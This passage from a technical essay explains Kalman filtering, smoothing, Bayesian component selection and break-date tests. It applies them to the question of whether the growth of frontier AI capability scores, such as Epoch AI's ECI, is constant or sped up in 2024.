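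With so little data, it is safer to leave the cycle out of the main model and check whether adding one changes the conclusions. A cycle and noise can be hard to estimate together even with a long series. The Stata manual drops the noise term when it adds a cycle to a model of weekly unemployment claims, although the series has 2,303 observations.

### Predict, compare and update

The Kalman filter estimates the hidden level and slope by processing the scores in order. It stores a current estimate of each, the variance of each estimate, and the covariance between their errors. For every new score it goes through three steps:

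1. **Predict.** Add the growth expected since the last score to the level. Increase the variances to allow for the shocks that may have occurred in the meantime.
2. **Compare.** Subtract the predicted score from the observed one. The variance of this forecast error, *f*, is the predicted level variance plus the noise variance.
3. **Update.** Move the level by a share of the error equal to the predicted level variance divided by *f*. Move the slope by the level-slope covariance divided by *f*, times the error.

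In this invented example, the estimated level is 165, the slope is 14 points a year, and there is no cycle. Three months later, a new model scores 172. The predicted level variance is 4, the level-slope covariance is 2, and the noise variance is 4.

predicted level = 165 + 14 × 0.25 = 168.5

forecast error = 172 − 168.5 = 3.5

*f* = 4 + 4 = 8

new level = 168.5 + (4/8) × 3.5 = 170.25

new slope = 14 + (2/8) × 3.5 = 14.875

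The filter attributes half of the prediction error to the level and the rest to noise. It also raises the slope estimate, even though the slope isn't measured directly, because the errors in the predicted level and slope have a positive covariance. If growth is faster than estimated, the level will usually be higher than predicted too, so a high score is weak evidence of faster growth.

One record provides a good deal of information about the current level of capability but very little about how fast it is growing. The update halves the level variance, from 4 to 2. If the slope variance was also 4 before the update, it falls only to 3.5, which reduces the standard error of the growth rate from 2 points a year to about 1.9.

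The estimates also depend on the assumed noise variance. With a variance of 12, the same score would give a level of 169.4 and a slope of 14.4, whereas a variance of 1 would give a level of 171.3 and a slope of 15.4. Two analysts who assumed different amounts of measurement error could therefore report growth rates one point apart from the same data.

Analysts usually estimate the unknown variances by maximum likelihood. They run the filter with many trial values and add up, over all the scores,

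−½ (ln *f* + error²/*f*)

This sum is the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, and the best variances are those that maximize it. If the variances are too small, the errors are large compared with *f*, and the second term lowers the sum. If they are too large, the first term lowers it.

### Smoothing

The filter's estimate for any date uses only the scores available by then. A smoother works backward from the last score and revises each estimate using the later scores. *Gaussian Process State-Space Modeling and Particle Filtering for Time Series Decomposition* (2025) describes the standard two-stage procedure, a Kalman filter followed by a "fixed-interval" smoother, which uses all the data from a fixed period for every estimate.

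Suppose the next quarter's score in the invented example is 173, compared with a prediction of almost 174. Ignoring new shocks, and with the same noise variance and slope variance as above, the filter lowers the estimated slope from 14.875 to 14.6. The smoother also lowers the estimated level for the previous quarter from 170.25 to 169.9, attributing slightly more of that quarter's score of 172 to noise.

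The filtered estimates are the right ones for judging what a forecaster could have known at the time, and the smoothed estimates are the right ones for dating changes in growth. A chart of smoothed growth can show a speed-up starting before anyone at the time could have detected it.

### Irregular release dates

The equations above assume equal time steps, but new records can come a few weeks or most of a year apart. If an analyst numbered the records 1, 2, 3 and so on, the slope would measure points per record instead of points per year. With growth of 14 points a year and a record every seven weeks, each record would add 1.9 points. If companies began to release record-setting models twice as often while growth stayed at 14 points a year, each record would add 0.9 points, and the estimated slope would halve.

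Harvey (1990), in *Continuous time*, explains that a discrete-time model can handle missing observations but not irregular spacing, and that a continuous-time model solves the problem. Let *d* be the gap between two scores in years, and let *U* and *W* be the variances that shocks to the level and slope build up per year. The predicted level rises by *d* times the slope, and the shocks over the gap have:

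level-shock variance = *dU* + *d*³*W*/3

slope-shock variance = *dW*

covariance between them = *d*²*W*/2

The *d*³ term comes from changes in the slope during the gap. A slope shock early in the gap has time to change the level before the next score, while one just before the score has almost no effect on the level. Adding up these contributions gives *d*³*W*/3.

With *U* and *W* both set to 4 for illustration, shocks over a seven-week gap have a standard deviation of 0.7 points in the level and 0.7 points a year in the slope. Over eleven months, the standard deviations rise to 2.2 points and 1.9 points a year. Because its predictions are less reliable after a long gap, the filter gives more weight to the next score.

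The cycle needs a different equation, since "the previous two values" has no fixed meaning when gaps vary. The usual solution is a cycle that turns like the hand of a clock. If *p* is its period in years and ρ is the share of a swing that remains after a year, then

*c*(*t* + *d*) = ρ^*d* · [*c*(*t*) cos(2π*d*/*p*) + *c**(*t*) sin(2π*d*/*p*)] + shock

where *c** is a companion value that records whether the cycle is on its way up or down. The shock has a variance of (1 − ρ^(2*d*)) times the overall variance of the cycle. Jammalamadaka and colleagues use this kind of cycle in equal steps and require ρ to be below 1, since the swings would otherwise not die down.

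A simpler option is to divide time into months and treat months without a record as missing. Harvey (2006) notes in *Forecasting with Unobserved Components Time Series Models* that these models handle missing observations easily. The filter makes its prediction for a missing month and skips the update. Filling the empty months with the last record would be a mistake, because the filter would treat each repeated value as a new measurement showing no progress.

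Neither method accounts for the information in periods without a new record. Other companies released models during GPT-4's long lead, and none of them beat it. A statistical model fitted only to the records will show the frontier rising steadily through those months, when it may have stood still and then jumped. A more complete analysis would include the scores of models that did not set records.

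### Using published measurement errors

In many applications the noise variance is unknown and has to be estimated along with the rest of the model. This is particularly hard when each major release gets a single time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian describe for METR's data. Without repeated measurements, we can distinguish noise from a level shock only by whether later scores stay at the new level.

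Some of the error variances can be estimated from published intervals. If the errors are roughly normal, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which implies a standard deviation of 2.8 ECI points and a variance of 8. The interval for o3 is a third as wide, so its variance is about 0.9. If the variance of the predicted level were 4, the filter would move its estimate of the level a third of the way towards GPT-4's score and four-fifths of the way towards o3's.

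These published variances are only a lower limit for the noise, because they cover errors in measuring an AI model but not chance variation between training runs. One run may turn out unusually well for reasons that do not carry over to the next. The unobserved components model should therefore include an additional noise variance.

The intervals are also sometimes lopsided. The one for Gemini 2.0 Flash extends 10.9 points below the estimate but only 1.7 above it. For time horizons, taking logarithms reduces the asymmetry. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends 150 minutes below the estimate and 409 above it, but in doublings the distances are 0.9 and 1.2.

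Errors shared by several models are more serious. Epoch fits all ECI scores jointly, and METR tests most models on the same tasks, so a faulty set of tasks can make a whole generation of models look better than it is. The standard filter assumes that errors are independent from one score to the next, so it would treat a run of scores that are all too high as a real rise in the level. The narrower the published intervals, the more certain that rise would appear.

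### Variances estimated as exactly zero

Maximum likelihood often estimates a small variance as exactly zero. A variance can't be negative, so samples that happen to show less movement than usual all give an estimate of zero. When this happens to the slope-shock variance, *W*, the estimate can be mistaken for proof that growth is constant.

Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (1998), measured how often this happens in simulated data. Each simulated series consists of noise around a slowly drifting mean and could stand for yearly or quarterly growth. They defined the amount of drift as the typical step in the mean divided by the typical noise, multiplied by the number of observations. The table shows how often each method estimated the drift as exactly zero.

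| True drift | Maximum likelihood, starting mean estimated | Maximum likelihood, starting mean averaged out | Stock and Watson's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Suppose we have four years of quarterly AI capability gains, with independent shocks of about 1 point each quarter. A drift of 5 then means that the annualized growth rate typically moves by 1.25 points each quarter, and by about 5 points over the whole period. A change that large would matter a great deal to any forecast, yet maximum likelihood would estimate a perfectly constant growth rate in roughly a third to two-thirds of samples. These fractions come from simulations with 500 observations, so they are only a rough guide to what happens with 16.

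Stock and Watson's own estimator starts from a statistic that tests whether the mean is constant. It then finds the amount of drift at which the observed statistic would equal the median across simulated series. When they applied it to the growth of US output per person, the highest estimate implied that the trend annual growth rate had fallen by 0.9 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1990s. Maximum likelihood estimates implied a fall of between 0 and 0.2 points.

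A variance estimate of zero is thus weak evidence of stability in a short series. The Stata manual advises users to drop a component if its variance is approaching zero, but only to get the calculation to finish, not as a method for choosing between models. Bayesian tests instead calculate a probability that the variance is zero.

### When the trend contaminates the cycle

If the equation for the trend is wrong, some of the error ends up in the estimated cycle. Forneron and Qu (2026), in *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models*, show this by fitting Watson's model, in which the trend has a constant average growth rate, to US output from 1947 to 2023. Actual growth changed gradually over that period, and the filter's trend estimate did not fully adjust. The estimated trend is below actual output throughout 1965–2008, so the estimated cycle is positive even during recessions. Taken literally,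 this would mean that the US economy was in a boom for over forty years.

A more flexible trend fixed most of this. Forneron and Qu added slow waves with periods of at least 20 years to a straight line, so that the trend could bend gradually without following individual recessions. Using this trend and their own version of the filter, they estimated a cycle that averages about zero and turns at roughly the dates of the official recessions.

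The same error could make a lasting acceleration in AI look like a slump followed by a recovery. Suppose the frontier rises by 6 points a year for eighteen months and then by 14 points a year for two years, a total of 37 points. A straight line from the first point to the last rises by 10.6 points a year, and the frontier is almost 7 points below it when the growth rate changes. A model with a fixed slope and a flexible cycle could fit this gap as a temporary dip. It would then forecast growth of about 10.6 points a year, even though the frontier had risen by 14 points a year for the last two years.

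A close fit to the data does not rule out such errors. In a simulated economy, Forneron and Qu deliberately misspecified one equation, the central bank's rule for setting interest rates. The filter still reproduced inflation perfectly, but only by distorting the hidden shocks, and its estimates of the interest-rate shocks matched the true ones with an R² of just 0.80. Each biased update feeds into the next prediction, so a larger sample does not fix the problem.

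The opposite error also occurs. *Fractional trends and cycles in macroeconomic time series* (Hartl, Tschernig and Weber, 2020) considers a trend in which the effects of shocks build up over time, as they do when the slope moves. Modeling such a trend as a random walk with a fixed slope overestimates the variance of the trend shocks and produces a jumpy trend and a noisy cycle. In AI data, a gradual change in growth might then look like a series of lucky jumps in the level. It would be sensible to fit one model with a fixed slope and another with a moving slope, and to distrust any cycle that appears in only one of them.

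### When trend and cycle move together

The standard model assumes that shocks to the trend and to the cycle are unrelated. Morley and colleagues dropped this assumption for US output and got a very different result from the same data:

| | Correlation fixed at zero | Correlation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of trend and cycle shocks | 0 | −0.91 |
| Typical trend shock per quarter | 0.69% | 1.24% |
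| Period of the cycle | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |

Fixing the correlation at zero gives output a smooth trend with large, long swings around it. If the correlation is estimated instead, most of the movement is in the trend, and the cycle is small and short. A likelihood-ratio test rejects zero correlation only narrowly (p = 0.048), so even half a century of quarterly data left considerable doubt about how to divide growth between trend and cycle.

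A strong negative correlation is plausible for technologies. Morley and colleagues give the example of the internet. Its invention raised the level that output would eventually reach, but output took time to get there, so the economy was at first below its new trend. Similarly, the trend in AI capabilities could jump when researchers discovered a new training method, and released models would lag behind the trend until companies put the method to use. The fast growth that followed would be released models catching up with the trend, not a lasting rise in the growth rate.

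Capability scores alone are unlikely to be enough to separate trend, cycle and noise. A model with only a random walk and noise has three unknowns, the variances of the two shocks and their correlation, but the data provide only two useful numbers, the variance of the changes and the covariance between neighbouring changes. Adding a second-order cycle makes it possible in principle to estimate the correlation, but a few years of AI data aren't enough to estimate the cycle reliably.

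### Revisions at the end of the series

Forecasters most need the latest estimate of growth, but it is also the least reliable because the smoother has only earlier scores to use. In the middle of a series, it can use scores from before and after a date. In a long series whose growth rate drifts slowly compared with the noise in its yearly or quarterly gains, the latest growth estimate has about twice the variance of one in the middle.

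The filter also takes time to reflect a lasting change. If quarterly gains are free of measurement error and the slope-shock variance is a tenth of the level-shock variance, each new gain moves the growth estimate 27% of the way towards the observed pace once the filter has settled. If growth then jumps from 6 to 14 points a year, the estimate is 8.2 after one quarter and only 11.7 after a year. A larger *W* would speed up the response, but it would also make the estimate react more to every random jump in the level.

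Ho and colleagues found a mild case of this with simple trend lines. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. Nobody could have seen from the scores available then that growth was about to pick up.

In AI the data also change, because Epoch AI re-estimates old ECI scores along with new ones, so the growth estimate can change even if nobody has released a new model. If a later edition of the index lowered the score of 172 in the invented example to 170, the slope estimate after that score would be 14.4 instead of 14.9.

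## Bayesian tests of which components change over time

In an unobserved components model, a constant trend growth rate means that the slope-shock variance, *W*, is exactly zero. This is awkward to test because a variance can't be negative, so zero lies at the edge of the allowed values. Bayesian methods avoid this difficulty and produce a probability that the trend growth rate is constant. That probability depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions, and the shorter the series, the more it depends on them.

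### Why ordinary tests misbehave at zero

A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better a model fits when a restriction is lifted. Its usual critical values are based on the assumption that the estimate can fall above or below the true value when the restriction is true. Under that assumption, if a single restriction is tested and is true, twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of samples.

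An estimate of *W* cannot be negative. When growth is truly constant, maximum likelihood usually estimates *W* as exactly zero, as in Stock and Watson's simulations. Lifting the restriction then yields no gain, so gains above 3.84 occur in fewer than 5% of samples. An analyst who used the standard table would accept constant growth too readily. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner (2009) point out in *Stochastic model specification search for Gaussian and partial non-Gaussian state space models* that information criteria such as BIC rest on the same assumptions.

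### Moving zero away from the edge

Their solution is to write the moving slope in a different way:

*g*ₜ = *g*₀ + *s* · *a*ₜ

Here *g*₀ is the starting growth rate, and *a* is a standard random walk, which starts at zero and takes random steps with variance 1. The multiplier *s* sets the size of the movements, and *s*² equals *W*. Statisticians call this the non-centred form.

Suppose growth starts at 14 points a year, *s* is 2, and the random walk goes 0, 0.5, −0.3, 1.1. The growth rates are then 14, 15, 13.4 and 16.2. Changing *s* to −2 and flipping the sign of every value in the walk gives the same growth rates. The model can therefore allow negative values of *s*, which puts zero in the middle of the range rather than at the edge. When *s* is 0, growth stays at 14 whatever values the random walk takes.

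The level can have the same treatment. Let *m* be another standard random walk, *r*² the level-shock variance, and *A* the running total of *a*. Leaving out the cycle, the observed score is

*y*ₜ = μ₀ + *g*₀*t* + *r* · *m*ₜ + *s* · *A*ₜ + *e*ₜ

If we knew the two hidden paths, the model would be an ordinary regression with four coefficients. Testing whether the growth rate changes over time would then mean testing whether the regression needs the variable *A*.

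The symmetry between *s* and −*s* also allows a visual check. The estimated distribution of *s* has two peaks, one on each side of zero, if the growth rate changes over time, and one peak at zero if the growth rate is constant.

### Priors that rule out constancy in advance

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values a parameter might have before the data are seen. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. The conventional prior for variances used to be the inverse-gamma distribution, which makes the calculations easy but has zero density at zero.

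Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner simulated 100 observations around a constant level and found that the inverse-gamma prior pushed the posterior away from zero, falsely indicating that the level moved. A normal prior on *s*, centred at zero, correctly indicated a constant level. On quarterly British coal consumption from 1960 to 1982, the inverse-gamma prior suggested that level, slope and seasonal pattern all changed over time, while the normal prior supported only a changing slope. Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*, switched to normal priors for the same reason when they modelled US output growth. If an analysis of AI progress finds a changing growth rate under an inverse-gamma prior, that result may come from the prior rather than the data.

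### Switching components on and off

To compare models, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner multiply each coefficient by an indicator that is 1 if the model includes that term and 0 if it doesn't. Indicators for the starting slope, the level shocks and the slope shocks give eight possible models. For example, if the model includes only the starting slope, the trend is a straight line.

The method also applies to cycles and volatility. A cycle is written as an amplitude times a standard cycle, with an indicator that can set the amplitude to zero. For volatility, the logarithm of the noise variance is written as a starting value plus a multiplier times a third random walk. Setting that multiplier to zero makes the volatility constant.

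A computer then draws from the posterior by repeating four steps:

1. **Draw the indicators.** Treat the current hidden paths as known. Calculate how well each on-off combination explains the scores, convert the results into probabilities, and pick one combination at random with those probabilities.
2. **Draw the parameters.** Draw the noise variance and the coefficients of the components that are on. Set the other coefficients to zero.
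3. **Draw the hidden paths.** Run the Kalman filter forward through the data, then draw a path backward from the last date. A component that is off has no bearing on the scores, so its path is simply a fresh random walk.
4. **Flip the signs.** With probability one half, replace *s* and its path by their mirror images, and do the same for *r*. This makes the program visit both humps.

In the coal study, the program discarded its first 20,000 rounds and kept the next 100,000. It left all components on for the first 1,000 rounds to give the hidden paths sensible starting values.

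A model's share of the rounds estimates its posterior probability. The share of rounds in which a component is on, across all models, estimates the component's posterior inclusion probability. If the slope shocks are on in 75,000 of 100,000 rounds, the estimated probability that the growth rate changes over time is 75%.

That is almost exactly what happened with coal. With 92 quarterly observations, the slope's inclusion probability was 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Widening the prior variance tenfold left it at 0.74 but lowered the inclusion probability of a changing seasonal pattern from 0.22 to 0.03. The best model was the same under every prior that Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner tried, although its share of the rounds ranged from 45% to 92%.

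A short series can still show clearly which components change if the changes are large. The search had less than six years of data on purse snatchings in a Chicago neighbourhood, but under every prior it selected a changing level and no growth. Changes in the slope are harder to detect because they affect the data only through the level.

### Marginal likelihoods

The older way to get the same probabilities is to calculate a marginal likelihood for each model, which is the probability density of the observed data averaged over the model's prior:

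*p*(data | model) = ∫ *p*(data | parameters, model) · *p*(parameters | model) d(parameters)

Maximum likelihood uses only the parameter values that fit best. The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over all parameter values, weighted by their prior probability. A flexible model has many values that fit badly, so an extra component raises the average only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh them. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, equals the odds between the models given the data if they were equally likely beforehand.

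Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner calculated all 32 marginal likelihoods for the coal data, and the probabilities were close to the shares of visits. The calculation took 494 minutes of computing time, against about 52 for the search. With the handful of models and few dozen records available for AI, either method would be quick.

### The Savage-Dickey ratio, with an example

Testing a single component doesn't require fitting a second model. The analyst fits the model with *s* free and calculates

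Savage-Dickey ratio = posterior density at *s* = 0 / prior density at *s* = 0

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the Bayes factor in favour of constant growth, provided that the other parameters have the same priors in both models. It is above 1 if the data make zero more plausible than it was under the prior, and exactly 1 if there are no data, because the posterior is then the same as the prior. Kohns and Bhattacharjee recommend the ratio for testing whether the variances in their model are zero. It works only because the non-centred form gives *s* = 0 a proper prior density.

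Suppose measured growth rises by 3 points a year from one year to the next, with a standard error of 2 points on the change. If the true growth rate typically moves by *s* points between years, the measured change has a variance of *s*² + 4. The best-fitting *s* is about 2.2, which makes the observed change only 1.25 times as likely as constant growth does, so no prior on *s* could make this strong evidence that growth changes over time.

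The table gives the ratio for four normal priors centred at zero. The last column is for twenty such changes instead of one, with independent errors and a root-mean-square size of 3 points.

| Standard deviation of the prior on *s* | Ratio after one change | Ratio after twenty changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 2 points | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 10 points | 1.26 | 0.09 |
| 50 points | 3.2 | 0.46 |

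After one change, the ratio is close to 1 for any reasonable prior. If a fixed and a moving growth rate were equally likely at first, the same observation could put the probability of a moving growth rate at 53% (a ratio of 0.88) or 44% (a ratio of 1.26), depending on the prior.

Wider priors favour constant growth because they spread the moving-growth model over values such as 20 or 50, which would make a change of only 3 points surprising, and put little weight on values near 2.2, which fit such a change better. With a prior of 50 points, a single change that looks like mild evidence of movement counts 3 to 1 against it. A wide prior is therefore far from neutral, even though it seems to "let the data decide". A very narrow prior is uninformative because it makes the moving model almost the same as the constant one, so the ratio stays near 1.

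Twenty yearly changes are enough data to outweigh all but the most extreme prior. At a prior standard deviation of 2 points, the odds are 28 to 1 that the growth rate varies over time. But the ECI's frontier series covers only three and a half years, which is too short to contain twenty yearly changes.

### How the list of models shapes the answer

The choice of prior for one parameter matters little compared with the choice of models. In *A Bayesian Model Comparison for Trend-Cycle Decompositions of Output*, Grant and Chan (2017) calculated marginal likelihoods for several models of US quarterly output from 1947 to 2014. The last column of the table shows the probability of each model given these likelihoods, assuming all six models were equally likely beforehand.

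| Trend | Break in growth | Log marginal likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | None | −370.63 | 0.1% |
| Straight line | 2007 | −367.37 | 2% |
| Random walk, uncorrelated with the cycle | None | −370.54 | 0.1% |
| Random walk, correlated with the cycle | None | −365.02 | 22% |
| Random walk, correlated with the cycle | 2007 | −364.04 | 59% |
| Random walk, correlated with the cycle | 1973 and 2007 | −365.30 | 17% |

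The evidence that US growth slowed in 2007 depends on how the trend is modelled. With a straight-line trend, adding a break in 2007 improves the log marginal likelihood by 3.26, which gives odds of 26 to 1 in favour of the break. With a correlated random walk, the improvement is 0.98, and the odds are 2.7 to 1. The random walk can explain weak output after 2007 as a few negative shocks to the level of the trend, which a straight-line trend doesn't allow.

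Even 2.7 to 1 overstates the evidence for a break, because 2007 was the best of ten break dates that Grant and Chan tried, five in the 1970s and five from 2005 to 2009. If all ten were equally likely beforehand, the odds should be based on their average marginal likelihood. The odds in favour of a break then drop to 1.1 to 1 for the correlated random walk and 16 to 1 for the straight line. Under the correlated random walk, which fits better, 68 years of data with the deepest recession since the 1930s near the end barely favour a break. The same correction would apply to picking September 2024 as a break in AI progress after seeing the chart.

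Grant and Chan find much stronger evidence that trend and cycle shocks are correlated. Allowing for correlation raises the odds by a factor of 250, whereas Morley and colleagues had only narrowly rejected zero correlation on data up to 1998. The extra years of data and the priors may each explain part of the difference. Grant and Chan also cite a study that estimated the correlation at 0.18 in a model with a break in 2006, whereas their own estimate with a break in 2007 is −0.76. They suspect that this gap is due to the other study's priors, which it placed on transformed parameters.

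None of these models lets growth drift gradually. *Measuring the Output Gap Using Stochastic Model Specification Search* (Chan and Grant, 2017) uses 256 models, given by the combinations of eight on-off indicators, in which growth can be constant or drift but can't break at a particular date. The models also differ in whether they use inflation and unemployment, and in whether extreme shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies. Averaged over all the models, trend growth declines from about 4% a year in the 1960s to 3% between the early 1980s and the 2000s, and then to about 1% after the 2008 recession.

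The two studies' estimates of growth are nearly the same at the end of the sample, where the break model puts it at 1.5%, but they differ over the previous sixty years. In the break model, growth stays at 3.4% and then drops suddenly, while in the other study it has been falling since the 1960s. Each search could find only the kind of change included in its list of candidate models.

The estimated split between trend and cycle depends more on the choice of model than the estimated growth rate does. When Grant and Chan added inflation to the model with a 2007 break, the estimated correlation between trend and cycle shocks was −0.18. With unemployment instead, it was −0.86, and the trend shocks had almost four times the variance. But in both versions, estimated growth after 2007 was between 1.1% and 1.4% a year. In *Reconciling Output Gaps*, Grant and Chan (2016) attribute another long-standing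 disagreement, about the size of US business cycles, to how the trend is modelled. The popular Hodrick-Prescott filter implicitly assumes a moving slope and no level shocks, and it produces large, persistent cycles, while the correlated random walk produces small ones.

One response to this is to average over models. In the table above, the three correlated models have 98% of the probability, and their estimates of trend growth after 2007 are 3.1% without a break, 1.5% with one break and 1.3% with two. Their probability-weighted average is about 1.8%. This average is a better basis for a forecast than the top model alone because it allows for the possibility that nothing changed. But it covers only the uncertainty between models on the list.

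The probability that *s* = 0 is better understood as the probability that growth is either constant or drifting very slowly, because the two make the same predictions in a short series. If it is read literally, a critic could fairly object that nobody believes the hypothesis being tested, since the growth rate of AI capabilities is surely not exactly constant. Forecasters need to know whether *s* is large enough to matter over the next few years, and the full posterior of *s* is more useful for that than a test of whether *s* is zero.

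### What studies of AI progress have used instead

Two searches of arXiv turned up no study that applies an unobserved components model or a Bayesian model search to AI benchmark or compute data, though one may exist elsewhere, for example among economists' working papers. Well-known analyses of AI trends use simpler methods, and none of the four below estimates the probability that growth is constant.

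Whitfill and colleagues base their theory on constant growth, because OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models both follow roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale for 2018–2025. Ho and colleagues fit a straight line to the frontier and extend it three years, to a gain of 1.8 units on their scale by October 2028. They mention that the line might bend in either direction because of slower compute growth or AI-assisted research.

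Ge and colleagues compare different shapes of growth by their average squared error on the data used to fit them, which does not penalize flexibility. A marginal likelihood would penalize a sigmoid's flexibility, because it averages the fit over all the ceilings and turning points the sigmoid could have had.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) comes closer to letting the rate of progress vary. It separates the contributions of compute, shared algorithmic progress and individual companies to benchmark scores, and divides time into three periods, each with its own level. As a check, it replaces the three periods with quarters, some of which have too few models, and then with a quadratic curve in months. Separate periods don't impose a shape on progress, but each level is estimated only from the few models in its period. A random-walk slope would let each period's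 estimate also use data from neighbouring periods.

### Setting up the test on the ECI frontier

The test needs a frozen copy of the data, because Epoch AI's revisions change old scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, uses one made in April 2026. It also notes that the ECI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across all settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, so a model tested in more settings has more chances at a high score. Rebuilding the index from scores at a fixed setting could show whether this has steepened the trend.

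The series would consist of the roughly eighteen record-setting scores since GPT-4, dated by day. Between records, the hidden paths would move in steps whose variance is proportional to the gap in years. The noise would have a known part, from Epoch's published intervals, and an unknown part, for luck in training. Leaving out the known part would be risky in a test for changing volatility, because better measurement could then look like steadier progress.

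Three indicators cover the main possibilities: level shocks, a moving slope and changing volatility. Grant and Chan's results depend heavily on which kinds of change are allowed, so each of the eight combinations of these indicators should appear in three versions: with no break, with one level shift and with one sudden slope change. The prior for the break date should cover the whole series. A cycle should be included only in a separate check.

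Weighting these 24 models equally would bias the test against constant growth, giving it a prior probability of one third. Growth is constant only in the 8 models that have neither slope shocks nor a sudden slope change. Giving each of those 8 models twice the weight of each of the other 16 raises the prior probability to one half.

Switching components off can affect whether a model detects a break, as Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner show with child pedestrian casualties in the Austrian city of Linz. A law of October 1994 required drivers to stop for pedestrians who wanted to use a crossing. When the level, slope and seasonal pattern could all change over time, the law's effect was not statistically significant, because a changing level could account for the drop in casualties. The search found that none of the three needed to change, and with a fixed level the effect was clear. For AI, a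 freely changing level could similarly hide a jump when reasoning models arrived.

The prior on *s* should reflect plausible changes in growth. With *s* = 4, the growth rate, measured in points a year, typically changes by about 7.5 over three and a half years. This is close to the difference between Epoch's rates of 6 for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, so a prior standard deviation of 4 is reasonable. An analyst should also report results for standard deviations of 1, 2 and 8. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016) uses the same form with a normal prior for regression coefficients that change over time, so an analyst could test the compute slope in the same way.

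A rough calculation suggests that the test could detect only a large change in growth. The thirteen records from September 2024 to June 2026 are on average 1.2 points from their trend line, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the records were evenly spaced and their errors independent, the difference in growth between the first six and the last seven would have a standard error of about 3 points a year. A true rise from 11 to 17 points a year would then be only two standard errors. In the worked example, a change of 1.5 standard errors left the ratio near 1 for any reasonable prior, and a change of that size here, about 4.5 points a year, would do the same.

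The comparison with GPT-4 and the other early records covers a longer period, but it depends heavily on a single uncertain score. An analyst should therefore repeat the test without GPT-4 and on an older edition of the index. It would also help to run the test on simulated series with the same dates and errors, half with constant growth and half with changing growth. If the inclusion probabilities for the two halves largely overlap, a value such as 60% on the real data would be very weak evidence about whether growth changes.

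## Break tests, growth curves and the speed-up of 2024

Most researchers who have looked for a change in the pace of AI progress fit one line to the early models and another to the later ones, rather than running a Bayesian search. They then check whether the two lines fit or predict better than a single line. On several measures they do, and the change falls in 2024. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers chose the break date and, to a surprising degree, on GPT-4.

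### Two lines instead of one

Segmented regression fits two lines that meet at a break date:

*y* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · max(0, *t* − τ) + error

Here *t* is time and τ is the break date. Growth is *b* per year before the break and *b* + *c* per year after it. If the break date is known, this is an ordinary regression. Otherwise, the analyst fits the equation for every candidate date and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

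The table does this for the 18 record scores from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) in the September edition of Epoch AI's ECI.

| Break date | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 13.6 | 167 |
| 29 February 2024 | 0.7 | 15.8 | 31 |
| 1 April 2024 | 1.8 | 16.0 | 33 |
| 1 July 2024 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 58 |
| 1 October 2024 | 7.9 | 16.9 | 97 |
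| 1 January 2025 | 10.1 | 16.9 | 126 |

Adding a break in early 2024 removes four-fifths of the squared error. The date of the break is much less certain. Every date between March 2023 and the end of February 2024 fits equally well, because GPT-4 is the only record before any of these dates, and the slope before the break can always be adjusted so that the line passes through a single point.

If the two lines don't have to meet at the break, the best break date moves to September 2024, just before OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. The sum of squared errors falls to 19. Growth is then 2.3 points a year before the break and 14.2 after it, with a jump of about 8 points at the break. When the lines must meet, the best date from the same 18 scores is February 2024 or earlier.

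### Why the usual p-value is wrong

If an analyst had named a break date in advance, the usual test statistic would be the reduction in squared error from allowing a break there, divided by the remaining error variance. With one extra coefficient and a large sample, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if growth never changed.

That threshold no longer applies when the analyst searches many break dates and reports the largest statistic. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so the chance for ten dates is lower, but still well above 5%.

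In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the biggest statistic from a search over possible break dates tends to be when nothing has changed. If one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the sample, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to almost 9. For the ECI records, the statistic for a break in April 2024 is about 60, which would seem to confirm the break.

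His table doesn't apply here because it assumes explanatory variables without a trend, and the explanatory variable here is time. A bootstrap avoids this problem. The analyst fits a single line to the data, generates an artificial series with the same dates and the same amount of scatter around that line, and runs the whole search on it, including the choice of break date. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the best statistic gets when there is no break. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose best statistic is larger than that of the real series.

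The strength of the evidence for a break depends on what "no break" means. If the artificial series scatter independently around a straight line, a statistic of 60 will almost never occur. But growth can also be constant on average while shocks permanently change the level, as in the random walk with drift described earlier. Such a series moves away from any straight line and produces kinks by chance. Under that assumption, the shocks in the 18 ECI records have a standard deviation of about 5 points over a year. The frontier rose by 3.0 points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and by 16.5 a year afterwards. That difference is between two and three standard errors, but a test that searches over break dates requires about three. The evidence for a break is therefore overwhelming when compared with a straight line plus noise but inconclusive when compared with a random walk, much as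 Grant and Chan found for US growth in 2007.

The random-walk calculation probably understates the evidence somewhat. It counts measurement error as permanent shocks, which makes the shocks look larger than they are.

### Penalties and forecasts

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) takes another approach and charges each model for its parameters:

BIC = *n* · ln(SSE/*n*) + *k* · ln *n*

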